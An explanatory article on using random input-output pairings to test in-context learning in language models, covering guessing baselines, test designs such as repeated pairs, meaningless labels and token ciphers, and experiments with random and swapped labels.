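# Arbitrary String-to-String Mappings as a Test of In-Context Learning

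## In-context learning and the ways a model can get an answer right

In-context learning is a language model's use of information in its prompt to do a task, without any change to the model itself. A user writes out a few solved examples and then an unsolved one, and the model continues the text with an answer. OpenAI's GPT-3 made the technique famous in 2020, and researchers have disagreed ever since about how much of the answer comes from the examples and how much from what the model had already learned. Tests with arbitrary string-to-string mappings bear on that disagreement. The tester makes a list of inputs, assigns each one a random output, shows the model the list, and then asks for the output that goes with one of the inputs.

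### How a language model produces text

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports an average of about 0.7 words per token for that model. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could follow. The software running the model picks one, often the most likely, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

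The model turns the sequence into probabilities using a very large set of numbers called weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. During training, the model predicts the next token of some existing text, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the true next token slightly more likely. OpenAI trained GPT-3 this way on 300 billion tokens. If "dog" and "Hund" appear together often enough in the training text, the adjustments leave a trace of the link, though nobody can point to the number that holds it. The weights don't change after training, and they contain whatever lasting knowledge the model has.

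The prompt is the text a model receives when someone uses it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are built around an operation called attention. At each position in the text, attention scores the earlier positions for relevance and brings forward information from those that score highly, so the prediction at the end of a prompt can depend on a word forty lines earlier. The model can therefore use information from both its weights, which are the same for every user, and the prompt, which is new each time.

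*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) gives an everyday example of the second: a model asked to write a new file for a software project can match the style of the existing files. Prompts in research tend to be more structured, with demonstrations, each an input paired with its output, followed by a query, the input whose output the model must give. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the main difference between in-context learning and both pretraining and fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) is that in-context learning doesn't change the model's weights.

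### Three routes to a right answer

A prompt might contain three demonstrations, each an English word followed by its German translation (cat → Katze, owl → Eule, nettle → Nessel), and then a query.

Suppose the query is "dog". The right answer, "Hund", can't be worked out from the three pairs, so the model must already have the link in its weights. The demonstrations can only show that the task is to translate English into German and that a single noun is enough. Answering from content stored in the weights during training is memorisation. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same prompt as an example of a task that needs stored knowledge. It defines memorisation broadly, to include models trained on the exact prompt and answer as well as models trained on text with similar statistics.

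Now suppose the query is "kettle", which is "Kessel" in German. A reader who knows no German has a fair chance of getting this right, because the demonstration "nettle → Nessel" shows a rule that also works here, which is to capitalise the first letter and change "tt" to "ss" and "le" to "el". Generalisation means answering correctly for an input that was not among the demonstrations. The answer "Hund" also fits that definition if we look only at the output, which is part of the problem. The rule is a poor one, since it turns "bottle" into "Bossel" when the German word is "Flasche".

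If the query is "owl", the task is even simpler because the pair is already in the prompt. A model can find "owl" and copy the "Eule" that follows it, without using any German or any rule.

But a model with decent German gets all three right anyway, so correct answers don't show how it got them. "Eule" may have come from the prompt, the weights or both, and "Kessel" from the rule, the weights or both, since both sources can raise the probability of the same token. If the model answered "Bossel" for "bottle", that error would show it had applied the rule.

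The usual score on few-shot tasks (those whose prompts hold several demonstrations) counts correct answers or, for translation, measures how closely the output matches a human version. It does not show how the model reached its answer. It also tends to leave out the "owl" case. Brown and colleagues, for instance, normally drew demonstrations from a task's training set and queries from a separate test set, so the prompt would not usually contain the answer to a query.

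A steady score can hide changes in how a model reaches its answers, as Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. They took checkpoints of the open model OLMo3 from many points in its training and tested them with ordinary few-shot prompts on ten common datasets. The scores were stable from one checkpoint to the next. Then they swapped the labels on eight sets of reviews, questions and other short texts, so that the demonstrations consistently labeled a great film "Negative" and a terrible one "Positive". Given a new positive review, a model that relies on the associations in its weights answers "Positive", while a model that follows the demonstrations answers "Negative". On this test, the checkpoints switched back and forth between these two behaviors.

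Another of their tests used simple sums and subtractions whose answers were 1, 2, 3 in order, followed by a problem that broke the pattern, 68 − 60. Continuing the pattern gives 4, while doing the arithmetic gives 8. The larger OLMo3 model scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. These were unfinished models, and a finished one does not change from week to week. But the tests show that the way a model reaches its answers can change completely while its standard score stays steady. They also show that "using the prompt" covers more than one thing, since a model should follow the demonstrations in the review test but ignore their most obvious pattern in the arithmetic test.

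### Learning a task or locating it

The question of what demonstrations contribute goes back to the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Brown and colleagues ran the model with an instruction and no demonstrations (zero-shot), one demonstration (one-shot), or as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). More demonstrations usually meant better results. On French-to-English translation, the model's score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, was 21.2 zero-shot, 33.7 one-shot and 39.2 few-shot. The gaps between the three conditions often widened as models got bigger, and Brown and colleagues suggested that bigger models were perhaps better at learning from demonstrations.

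The text made a more cautious claim than the title. A footnote left open whether the model learns new tasks from scratch or recognises patterns from training. The limitations section placed tasks on a spectrum between the two and put translation at the recognition end, as something that "clearly must be learned during pretraining".

For the other end of the spectrum, Brown and colleagues invented tasks that the training text was unlikely to contain. In one, they put random punctuation or spaces between the letters of a word ("s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n") and asked the model to restore it. GPT-3 got 8% right with no demonstrations, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. In another, they gave the model the definition of a made-up word and asked it to use the word in a sentence. It produced plausible sentences for all five words they tried. Brown and colleagues concluded from the scrambled words that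 the model appeared to learn at test time.

This was the paper's best evidence for learning, but it was mixed. The correct output was always a common English word, and GPT-3 had encountered an enormous amount of English spelling in training. It needed that knowledge for the anagram tasks in the same set ("criroptuon" for "corruption"), because the scrambling does not determine the original and the solver has to search for a word that exists. The demonstrations clearly had some effect, but the scores did not measure how much of each answer came from them.

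The first objections to the GPT-3 paper came within days. In late May 2020, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist published "GPT-3: a disappointing paper", which criticized the arithmetic results in particular. OpenAI had given the model fifty worked sums before each query, and nostalgebraist asked what the fiftieth could add to the first forty-nine. A model that can already add needs examples, at most, to identify the task as addition. Fifty examples make sense only if there are strange alternatives to rule out, such as a version of addition in which "52" means 37.

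Brown and colleagues had addressed the simplest worry, that GPT-3 was recalling answers from its training text, by searching that text for 2,000 of their three-digit additions and finding only 17. nostalgebraist described two other things the model might be doing. It might have learned real arithmetic in training, in which case the demonstrations should hardly matter. Or it might have a general ability to work out any formal system from examples, including "fake arithmetics" where the plus sign means something else, in which case the demonstrations would matter a great deal. Sums that use the ordinary meaning of "+" are a poor way to distinguish between these two explanations.

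The results in the GPT-3 paper favour the stored-skill explanation, but not completely. On two-digit addition, the model scored 76.9% with no demonstrations, 99.6% with one and 100% with the full set, so nearly all the improvement came from the first demonstration. On three-digit addition, it scored 34.2%, 65.5% and 80.4%. The later demonstrations added about 15 points on this task, which is more than one would expect if they only identified the task.

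Readers on the forum LessWrong, where the post also appeared, objected. One argued that if arithmetic emerged at all in a large enough text predictor, that was strong evidence that the predictor could generalise. That may well be right, but it concerns what the model learned in training. A model could understand addition in general and still get nothing from the demonstrations except a cue to add. Nostalgebraist later judged that the post "holds up well in hindsight".

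In February 2021 the cue idea got a name and an experiment. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that the main function of demonstrations was "task location": they point the model to a task among the ones it has already learned. If so, some other pointer should do just as well. Reynolds and McDonell tried French-to-English translation with a bare format, the word "French", a colon and the sentence, then "English" and a colon. They compared it with OpenAI's own format, which they reran themselves. These are their BLEU scores on the larger of two models, which they took to be the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3:

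| Prompt format | No demonstrations | One | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Language names and colons | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |

With the plainer format, ten demonstrations added a tenth of a point. A single demonstration lowered the score, apparently because the model treated the example sentence as part of a continuing story and carried some of its content into the translation. Reynolds and McDonell also examined the failures of OpenAI's prompt without demonstrations, and found that the model had often continued in French or printed blanks instead of attempting a translation. Such low scores reflect a misunderstanding of the task, which demonstrations can correct without teaching the model any French.

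The experiment was small, with one language pair and two models. On the smaller model, the colon format without demonstrations scored 23.5, compared with 25.1 for OpenAI's format with ten demonstrations, although a prompt that introduced a "masterful French translator" scored 26.5. No prompt in the experiment matched the 38.3 that OpenAI had reported for the larger model with 64 demonstrations. So demonstrations may have helped with translation beyond showing the model which task to do.

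A larger limit is that translation is about the easiest case for task location. Nobody could learn French from ten sentences, so whatever French the model had must have come from training. A translation result is therefore weak evidence about tasks that training never covered. Later researchers call the two possibilities task recognition and task learning, and a Stanford AI Lab blog post recast the locating idea as Bayesian inference, but the dispute has lasted. In 2025, Niu and colleagues still described the field as split between those who see memorised data at work and those who see a genuine algorithm. De Wynter (2026), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, and that experiments are needed to establish what it amounts to in practice.

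### Making the pairing random

Such an experiment needs a task that the model cannot simply locate. One approach is that of Nostalgebraist's fake arithmetic, which keeps the familiar symbols but gives them meanings that no textbook contains. The German prompt can be changed in the same way, by keeping the English words and pairing each with a German noun drawn at random. The result might be cat → Gabel (fork), owl → Treppe (staircase) and nettle → Honig (honey).

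If the query is now "owl", a model that relies on its German will answer "Eule", which is wrong. Looking for a rule won't help either, because nothing about the word "owl" or about owls leads to "Treppe" (staircase). For the same reason, "dog" is no longer a fair query, since it has no right answer until someone draws a noun for it. The query has to be a word already in the list, and the model can learn that "owl" goes with "Treppe" only from the prompt, not from its weights.

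## How a test with arbitrary pairs is built

The list of English words paired with random German nouns is a small arbitrary mapping. To build a full test, the tester picks n different inputs and a pool of m possible outputs, then draws an output at random from the pool for each input. The prompt lists all n pairs in shuffled order and ends with one of the n inputs as a query. The right answer is the output drawn for that input.

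Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, formalizes the test to measure how much different kinds of model can remember. Inputs and outputs are single tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens, so the pool size m equals V. The n inputs all differ. Each output is drawn independently, with every token equally likely, so two inputs can share an output. Random filler tokens separate the pairs, and the query comes at the end after a special marker. A right answer carries log₂ V bits of information, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question with even odds. To be ready for any query, a model has to hold n times as much. With 20 pairs and 1,000 possible outputs, that is about 10 bits for each answer and 199 bits for the whole list.

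The tester also has to draw a new mapping for each prompt. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024), which compares model designs on small artificial tasks, includes a recall task and a memorisation task. In the recall task, the mapping stays the same within a sequence but changes between sequences, so the model has to read it from the sequence. In the memorisation task, the mapping never changes, and the model has to store it in its weights during training. A single line of text from one task could look just like a line from the other. *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (2025) pairs random eight-character strings but trains the model on those pairs instead of showing them in a prompt, so it doesn't test in-context learning even though the strings are random.

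### What guessing can achieve

If the tester draws each output independently and uniformly from a pool of m possibilities, someone who can't see the query's own pair has a 1 in m chance of guessing its output. The other pairs, a perfect knowledge of German and any apparent pattern don't improve those odds, because the draw doesn't depend on any of them.

The argument takes one line. Call the guess G and the hidden output Y. The guesser may favour some outputs over others, but each one is right with probability 1/m, and the guesser's own probabilities add up to 1:

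P(G = Y) = Σ P(G = g) × P(Y = g) = Σ P(G = g) × 1/m = 1/m

If each output is drawn uniformly and independently from m words, any guess made without reading the query's own pair is right with probability 1/m, however large the model. Both conditions are necessary. If the draw favoured common words and "Haus" (house) came up one time in ten, a model that always answered "Haus" would score 10%. If the draws weren't independent, the other pairs could help the model predict the answer.

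The same argument applies to a query that isn't in the list, such as "dog". Every answer is a guess, and the expected score is 1/m. A pure test of an arbitrary mapping therefore has to be a repeated-pair test, whose query is an input the prompt has already shown with its output. Because an arbitrary mapping has no rule to extend, the test rules out extending a rule as one explanation for a right answer, but it also can't show whether a model is able to do so.

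### Twenty pairs and a thousand outputs

If a tester pairs 20 English words with 20 different nouns from a pool of 1,000 German nouns, a model that picks a noun from the pool without using the prompt will be right 0.1% of the time. A model that picks at random from the 20 nouns in the prompt will be right 5% of the time, even though it hasn't learned which noun goes with which word.

This doesn't contradict the 1/m argument, because the 20 nouns include the query's own output. The model has read that output without connecting it to its input. Identifying the right answer takes about 10 bits of information. The model can get 5.6 of them from the answer set (the outputs that appear in the demonstrations) without matching any input to its output. The pairing supplies the other 4.3.

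A score of 4% or 5% on this test is thus no evidence that a model can retrieve pairs, although it is far above the 0.1% expected from blind guessing. Expanding the pool to a million nouns would make blind guessing almost always fail, but choosing at random among the 20 nouns in the prompt would still score 5%. Only more pairs would lower that figure, to 0.5% for 200 pairs. Drawing the nouns independently makes little difference, since occasional repeats raise the 5% to about 5.1%.

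Papers often report only the lower baseline. *Direct access attention* (Dennis, Patil and colleagues, 2026) used 512 possible outputs and gave chance as 1/512, or 0.2%. Its smallest test had 8 pairs, so a model that could tell the outputs from the other words but couldn't match them to inputs would score about 12.5% by guessing among them. In its largest test, with 512 pairs, the two baselines are practically the same.

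A small vocabulary raises both baselines. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used a ten-token vocabulary and sequences such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", where the right continuation is "2". The paper put random performance at 25%, and one of its models scored 78%. If a model retrieves a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest at 25%, its score is k + 0.25(1 − k), so 78% corresponds to retrieving about 71%. With thousands of possible outputs and hundreds of pairs, the correction for guessing would hardly matter.

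### Getting the answer by elimination

Using each output only once breaks the independence that the 1/m argument relies on. A guesser who sees every pair except the query's can rule out their n − 1 outputs. That leaves m − n + 1, so a guess among them is right with probability 1/(m − n + 1). When the pool is exactly as large as the list, only one output is left, and the guesser is certain to be right without seeing the query's pair.

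For 20 pairs with no output used twice, the three ways of guessing compare as follows:

| Size of pool (m) | Pick from the whole pool | Pick from the 20 outputs shown | Eliminate the other 19 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| 25 | 4% | 5% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 1% | 5% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 0.1% |

A model can even use elimination to answer a query that the prompt never showed. If a tester lists 19 of 20 pairs and asks for the twentieth, the one unused output must be right, so the model can answer correctly without generalising.

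To guess an output by elimination, the guesser has to know the pool of possible outputs. The pool is easy to identify if it is the digits 0 to 9 or the inputs in a different order, and much harder if it is 20 nouns from a dictionary. In the example from Fu and colleagues, the digits 1 to 4 each appear once, so a reader who knew that no digit repeats could cover the "2" and still work it out from the 4, 3 and 1. Random strings remove this danger because there are about 2.8 trillion strings of eight lowercase letters and digits, and crossing off a few hundred doesn't help the guesser.

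A similar flaw can appear when one prompt contains several queries. In the tests by Dennis and colleagues, each trial lists some pairs, adds 64 irrelevant words and then asks eight questions. If they had asked about each of eight pairs exactly once, a guesser could have scored 0.34 on average without retrieval, by crossing off each answer as it came up. The chance of a correct guess would have been 1 in 8 on the first question, 1 in 7 on the second, and so on up to certainty on the last. Dennis and colleagues therefore let the same question come up more than once. They also hid the answers to earlier questions so that a model couldn't copy them when a question was repeated.

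Teachers have the same problem with matching exercises. Loyola Marymount University's *Selected Response Items*, a guide to writing exams, advises making the two lists different lengths or telling students that they can use a response more than once. The equivalents here are a pool larger than the list and independent draws, and a tester can use both. *Calculating the random guess score of multiple-response and matching test items* points out that the expected score from guessing is harder to calculate for matching exercises than for true-or-false questions, and the same is true for prompts.

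### Four designs that are easy to confuse

Researchers describe several tests as having "random" or "arbitrary" labels, but the tests differ in what the tester randomises, whether the query is new, and what counts as a right answer.

A repeated-pair test is the design described so far:

```
cat → Gabel
owl → Treppe
nettle → Honig
owl →
```

The right answer is "Treppe", and only the second line supplies it.

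Another design keeps a real task and replaces its labels with meaningless ones. Here "foo" stands for positive reviews and "bar" for negative ones:

```
A joy from start to finish → foo
Dull and far too long → bar
I laughed all the way home → foo
Flat and lifeless →
```

The query is new, but the answer, "bar", isn't arbitrary in the way that "Treppe" is. A model that learned in training what an unhappy review sounds like only has to infer which symbol stands for unhappy reviews, and one or two demonstrations could in principle be enough. The test removes the learned link between a class and its name but leaves everything else the model learned about the classes.

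Labels that seem arbitrary can still carry meaning for a model. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) tried numbers, letters and symbols as labels, and found that models already associated "0" with negative reviews. They therefore assigned symbols to classes anew for each prompt, so that "0" meant positive in some prompts and negative in others. They also removed any wording that described the task. Swapped labels, like those in the review test by Wen, Wu and colleagues, work similarly, except that the meaning the model already learned for a label points to the wrong answer.

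Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, objected that meaningless labels leave the inputs readable, so a model may still recognise the task from them. Their own design changes the inputs. It replaces some of the tokens with unrelated ones and sticks to the same replacement throughout the prompt, as in a substitution cipher. They give the examples of "school" becoming "apple" and "love" becoming "today". If "window" also replaces "dull", a prompt could look like this:

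```
They today the songs → positive
A window plot → negative
I today this film → positive
Such a window speech →
```

The right answer is "negative". The query is a new sentence, and a model can either work out what "window" stands for or take a shortcut and notice only that "window" appeared with "negative". Either way, it has to use the prompt to give "window" a significance that the word doesn't normally have.

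Fang and colleagues swapped tokens only with others of similar frequency in Wikipedia, because models tend to do better with common words. They favoured demonstrations containing the tokens that had been replaced in the query, since a model can't decode a substitution it has never seen. A model could still infer the task from the unreplaced tokens, so they also ran a comparison with no cipher to solve, in which each occurrence of a token got its own random replacement. "School" might be "apple" in one line and "river" in the next. They measured learning by the gap between the two scores, which was small.

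*BDH-CQ* (2026) uses a purer cipher on sequences of colours. Each task has its own rule for exchanging colours, which the model must infer from the demonstrations and apply to two new sequences. If "red blue green" becomes "green red blue", then "blue blue red" must become "red red green". The whole sequence is new, but the prompt has shown what happens to each colour in it. For single colours, this is still a repeated-pair test, but the model must also look up several pairs and put the results in order.

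In the last design, the tester uses the ordinary labels but draws one afresh for each demonstration:

```
A joy from start to finish → negative
Dull and far too long → negative
I laughed all the way home → positive
Flat and lifeless →
```

The right answer is "negative" because the review is negative. The pairs contain no mapping from reviews to labels that could help with a new review, so a model has to rely on what it learned in training. The demonstrations can still show that the inputs are reviews and that the possible answers are "positive" and "negative". Pan and colleagues express this as the condition that the model's predicted probabilities depend on the set of inputs and the set of labels, but not on how they are paired. Models still beat chance on such prompts, which is evidence that they recognise the task.

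This design is the easiest to mistake for a repeated-pair test, since both use random outputs. The prompt above would become a repeated-pair test if the tester changed the query to "A joy from start to finish" and counted "negative" as correct. With the same demonstrations, the score would then measure retrieval from the prompt instead of prior knowledge. Someone who reads only that the labels were random can't tell which a researcher measured.

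| Design | Query | Right answer | What it removes | What can still produce a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pairs | An input from the prompt | The output shown with it | Stored answers and generalisation | Retrieving the pair; guessing from the answer set |
| Meaningless labels | A new input | The symbol for its real class | The stored link between a class and its name | Knowledge of the classes, plus the symbols' meaning from the prompt |
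| Consistent token substitution | A new input in the same cipher | Its real label or its encoded form | The usual meaning of the replaced tokens | The substitutions in the prompt, plus knowledge of any unchanged tokens |
| Labels drawn afresh | A new input | Its real label | Any useful mapping in the demonstrations | Recognising a familiar task |

Only the repeated-pair test rules out both stored answers and generalisation, provided the tester draws new pairs. The other designs are useful for different questions. For example, a cipher can show whether a model applies something it has just read to a new case, which a repeated-pair test can't.

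### Choices about the prompt

Two repeated-pair tests with the same number of pairs can differ a lot in difficulty, partly because their strings differ in length. Dennis and colleagues used single-token words, so each output was one token, either right or wrong. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) used long random identifiers called UUIDs, such as "9f4a92b9-5f69-4725-…", for both inputs and outputs. A model has to find the right identifier and then copy all of it. Finding it is likely to be harder, because after the first few characters, usually only one identifier in the list fits. But one wrong character makes the whole output wrong, so a failure could come from either step.

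The kind of string can also matter. *DENIAHL* (2024) compared lists of 50 pairs made of random letters, digits or a mixture, with items of length 32. It also found that the open model LLaMA-2 7B was almost perfect at finding a sentence in ordinary prose but did less well with random identifiers, perhaps because prose is closer to its training text. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* includes a version called fuzzy recall, whose inputs and outputs vary in length, so the model has to work out where each one begins and ends before it can match them.

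Separators help a model tell where each pair begins and ends. Niu and colleagues put "->" between an input and its output and a semicolon after each pair, while *Lost in the Middle* used JSON, a standard data format with quotation marks, colons and commas. Dennis and colleagues used no separators between pairs. One of their trials begins "otter violin cedar anchor quartz lantern", which the model has to treat as three pairs rather than, say, pairing "violin" with "cedar". They could omit separators because they trained their models on the task. A model given such a list without that training would have little to indicate how to divide it.

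Most of these tests show each pair once. Showing it more often gives the model more chances to find it, and some designs require repetition. One of Niu and colleagues' tasks hides a target token among unrelated ones, as in "40 ids node -> gluten". The model can't tell from a single line which of the three tokens goes with "gluten", so the prompt shows each target several times, with different unrelated tokens each time.

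A model may find pairs more easily near the beginning or end of a long list, so always querying the last pair can inflate its score. *Lost in the Middle* moved the relevant pair through lists of 75, 140 and 300 pairs and reported a score for each position. The query's position also had a large effect. With 300 pairs and the query at the end, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K) scored only 45.6% when the relevant pair was at the worst position. It scored 100% when the query appeared both before and after the list. Each position in these models can attend only to earlier ones, so the query can affect how the model processes the pairs only if it comes before them.

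Testers can also put irrelevant material between the list and the query, which makes retrieval harder without changing the mapping or the 1/m baseline. In Dennis and colleagues' trials, the 64 extra words come from the same vocabulary as the pairs, so a model can't learn to ignore certain words.

### Scoring the answer

Exact match, the strictest common scoring method, counts an answer only if it is identical to the right output. For single-token outputs, testers can check whether the model gave the right token the highest probability, as Niu and colleagues did on 1,000 examples per task. *Lost in the Middle* counted an answer if the right identifier appeared anywhere in it. This allows for an introductory phrase, but in principle it would also give full marks to a model that repeated the entire list. Format could still affect the score, because LongChat, an open model in that study, sometimes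 wrote code to look up the identifier instead of giving it, and so got no credit.

Accuracy also ignores near misses. If a model gives the right noun a probability of 30% and another noun 31%, exact match scores it zero, the same as if the pair had not been in the prompt. An alternative is to score the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. In the example with 20 pairs and 1,000 nouns, a model scores about −10 bits if it spreads its probability evenly over the whole pool, −4.3 if it spreads it evenly over the 20 nouns in the prompt, and 0 if it puts all of it on the right noun. The score therefore separates learning the set of answers from learning the pairing, at least for a model that spreads its probability evenly. Niu and colleagues used log-probability alongside accuracy for their unfinished models, since accuracy can make a gradual improvement look sudden.

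*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) applied the same kind of score to ordinary text. It used pairs of adjacent tokens that occurred twice in a passage but rarely in the training text, and measured the probability a model gave to the second token when the pair appeared again. For example, if a passage has mentioned Tim Rice, a model can use that mention to predict "Rice" the next time it reads "Tim". Ordinary text is a more natural setting but gives weaker control, because the model may have learned something about even a rare pair during training, and the surrounding sentence may offer clues.

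### Names for the same test

In machine learning, the test is most often called associative recall, with "key" for an input and "value" for an output. Arora and colleagues trace it to early neural network research, which drew on psychological models of how people associate and retrieve information. They cite John Hopfield's 1982 networks, which were designed for associative recall, and artificial tests from 2014 onwards that closely resemble this one. Although the artificial task is several years older, *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) credits a 2022 paper with introducing it. That paper did much to connect the task with in-context learning. Multi-query associative recall is the same task with several queries in a prompt.

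*Lost in the Middle* calls this task key-value retrieval, and other papers call it in-context recall or variable assignment. The task is older than large language models. *Associative Long Short-Term Memory* (2016) used it as a test, with lines such as "s(ml,a), s(qc,n), q(ml)", which set the variable "ml" to "a" and "qc" to "n" and then query the value of "ml".

These names cover two different experiments. *Associative Long Short-Term Memory*, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* and *Direct access attention* trained small models on many such lists and then tested them on new ones. The models learned a procedure for looking up pairs from thousands of examples, but their weights couldn't contain the new pairs themselves. In *Lost in the Middle* and the tests by Niu and colleagues, the models were trained on ordinary text, and the lists appeared only in the prompt. A high score in the first kind of experiment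 shows that a model design can learn to retrieve pairs, but only the second kind shows whether training on ordinary text is enough to produce that ability.

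## Random, swapped and meaningless labels on familiar tasks

Most of the early experiments on what demonstrations contribute changed the labels on a familiar task, such as telling good film reviews from bad ones, instead of using repeated pairs. Researchers wanted to separate two abilities, which Pan and colleagues defined in 2023. Task recognition means identifying a known task from the demonstrations and then doing it with what the model learned in training. Task learning means learning the mapping between inputs and outputs from the demonstrations themselves.

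With ordinary labels, the two abilities lead to the same answers. A model will label the next rave review "positive" whether it recognises the task as sentiment analysis or learns from the pairs that praise goes with "positive".

### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced each demonstration's label with one drawn at random from the task's own labels. They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, and ran each with two methods. The direct method picks the most probable label given the input, while the channel method picks the label that makes the input most probable. They used 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 for multiple choice, with 16 demonstrations in each prompt. Because of limited resources, they ran the two largest models on only six of the datasets.

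Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Scores fell further, by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, when Min and colleagues kept the task's set of labels but replaced the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source. Using random English words as labels lowered the direct method's scores by 5 to 16 points, but the channel method's by 2 at most. Adding demonstrations beyond about eight hardly helped, even with correct labels. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which answers are possible and how the prompt is laid out.

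The experiment shows that the models didn't rely on the pairs alone. If they had, random labels would have reduced them to guessing, but their scores stayed high. The experiment can't show that the models were unable to learn a mapping, because the prompts didn't contain one. In a two-class task with 16 random labels, about eight will be right and eight wrong, so even a perfect learner would do well to fall back on what it already knew. A high score is therefore expected whether or not a model can learn from pairs.

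A smaller experiment in the same paper, in which Min and colleagues made every label wrong, comes closer to a test of learning. In a two-class task, always giving the wrong label swaps the two labels, which creates a consistent mapping that a model could learn. At least three of the five classification datasets in this experiment had two classes. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 with extra training on few-shot prompts, kept 92% of the improvement that correct demonstrations had given it on classification. The scores of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, dropped by nearly 10%. So both models mostly ignored the mapping in their demonstrations. However, both were far smaller than GPT-3, and Min and colleagues suspected that MetaICL's extra training had made it more likely to ignore how inputs were paired with labels.

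### Inference about a hidden task

Indifference to random labels fits a theory by Xie and colleagues, *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2022), which gave the idea of task location a mathematical form. In this theory, a hidden "concept" lies behind each document in the training text, and a model that predicts text well has to infer it. A prompt is then one more document, and the demonstrations are evidence about its concept. Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, write the idea roughly as follows:

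P(answer | demonstrations, query) ≈ Σ P(answer | query, task) × P(task | demonstrations, query)

The sum runs over all the tasks that the prompt might represent. Each task's answer to the query is weighted by how probable that task is given the demonstrations. When one task is much more probable than the rest, it determines the answer.

An example with invented numbers shows what this predicts about labels. Suppose a model starts with odds of a million to one against reversed sentiment analysis, in which good reviews are labelled "negative". Suppose also that the ordinary task produces the expected label 90% of the time and the reversed task 10%. Each demonstration with a swapped label then multiplies the odds in favour of the reversed task by 0.9/0.1, or 9. After six demonstrations the factor is about 531,000, still short of a million. A seventh raises it to 4.8 million, and the model should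 switch. If the labels are random, about half of the demonstrations multiply the odds by 9 and half divide them by 9. These roughly cancel, so the model stays with ordinary sentiment analysis, much as Min and colleagues observed.

The theory can therefore accommodate both models that ignore random labels and models that follow swapped ones. It requires the model to give the reversed task some probability before seeing any demonstrations, because no number of demonstrations can raise a probability of zero. Much of the later argument is about whether the sum includes only tasks that occurred in training or new ones as well.

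Two replies to Min and colleagues argued that labels do matter. Yoo and colleagues revisited the comparison between correct and random labels in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) and concluded that correct labels matter. Kossen and colleagues took a middle position in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. In a passage that Krishna Kumar quotes in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), they wrote that the label relationships a model acquires in training have "a lasting effect that cannot be surmounted by in-context observations". The Bayesian account has trouble explaining a preference that never goes away, because in the worked example enough evidence overcomes any starting odds above zero.

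### Larger models and unfamiliar labels

In one experiment in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023) swapped labels on six two-class tasks to test whether models can learn a mapping from the prompt. They used 16 demonstrations per class and increased the share of swapped labels from none to all. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed a fully swapped prompt perfectly would get 0%, while a model that relied on its training would keep its usual score.

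Small models scored roughly the same with swapped labels as with correct ones. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels swapped to 22.5% with all of them swapped, which means it followed the prompt on about 77% of the queries. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. The original GPT-3 models, including the largest, fell only to about chance. With only 100 queries per task, sampling error could explain a difference of a few points, but not a fall of 68.

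Wei and colleagues then replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". This hurt small models much more than large ones, although the size a model needed to beat chance depended on the task. On film reviews, even small models beat chance. On RTE, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM was near chance with 8 billion and 62 billion weights and well above it with 540 billion. Wei and colleagues described the abilities to learn from swapped labels and from meaningless ones as emerging with scale. However, size is not the only factor, since *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied the swapped-label behaviour in a family of models with only 0.6 to 8 billion weights.

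Instruction tuning, further training on tasks phrased as instructions, made models better at using meaningless labels but worse at following swapped ones. The 8-billion-weight version of Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned PaLM, beat the plain version by 9.6 points with "foo" and "bar". But no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance when all the labels were swapped. Instruction tuning uses labels with their ordinary meanings, so it may strengthen a model's reliance on those meanings as well as its ability to use demonstrations. Symbol tuning, a later variant, trains on meaningless labels instead.

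Pan and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 16 classification datasets, with three families of models and three kinds of prompt:

| Setting | Labels in the demonstrations | Abilities that can help |
|---|---|---|
| GOLD | Correct | Recognition and learning |
| RANDOM | Ordinary labels drawn at random | Recognition |
| ABSTRACT | Numbers, letters or symbols used consistently | Learning |

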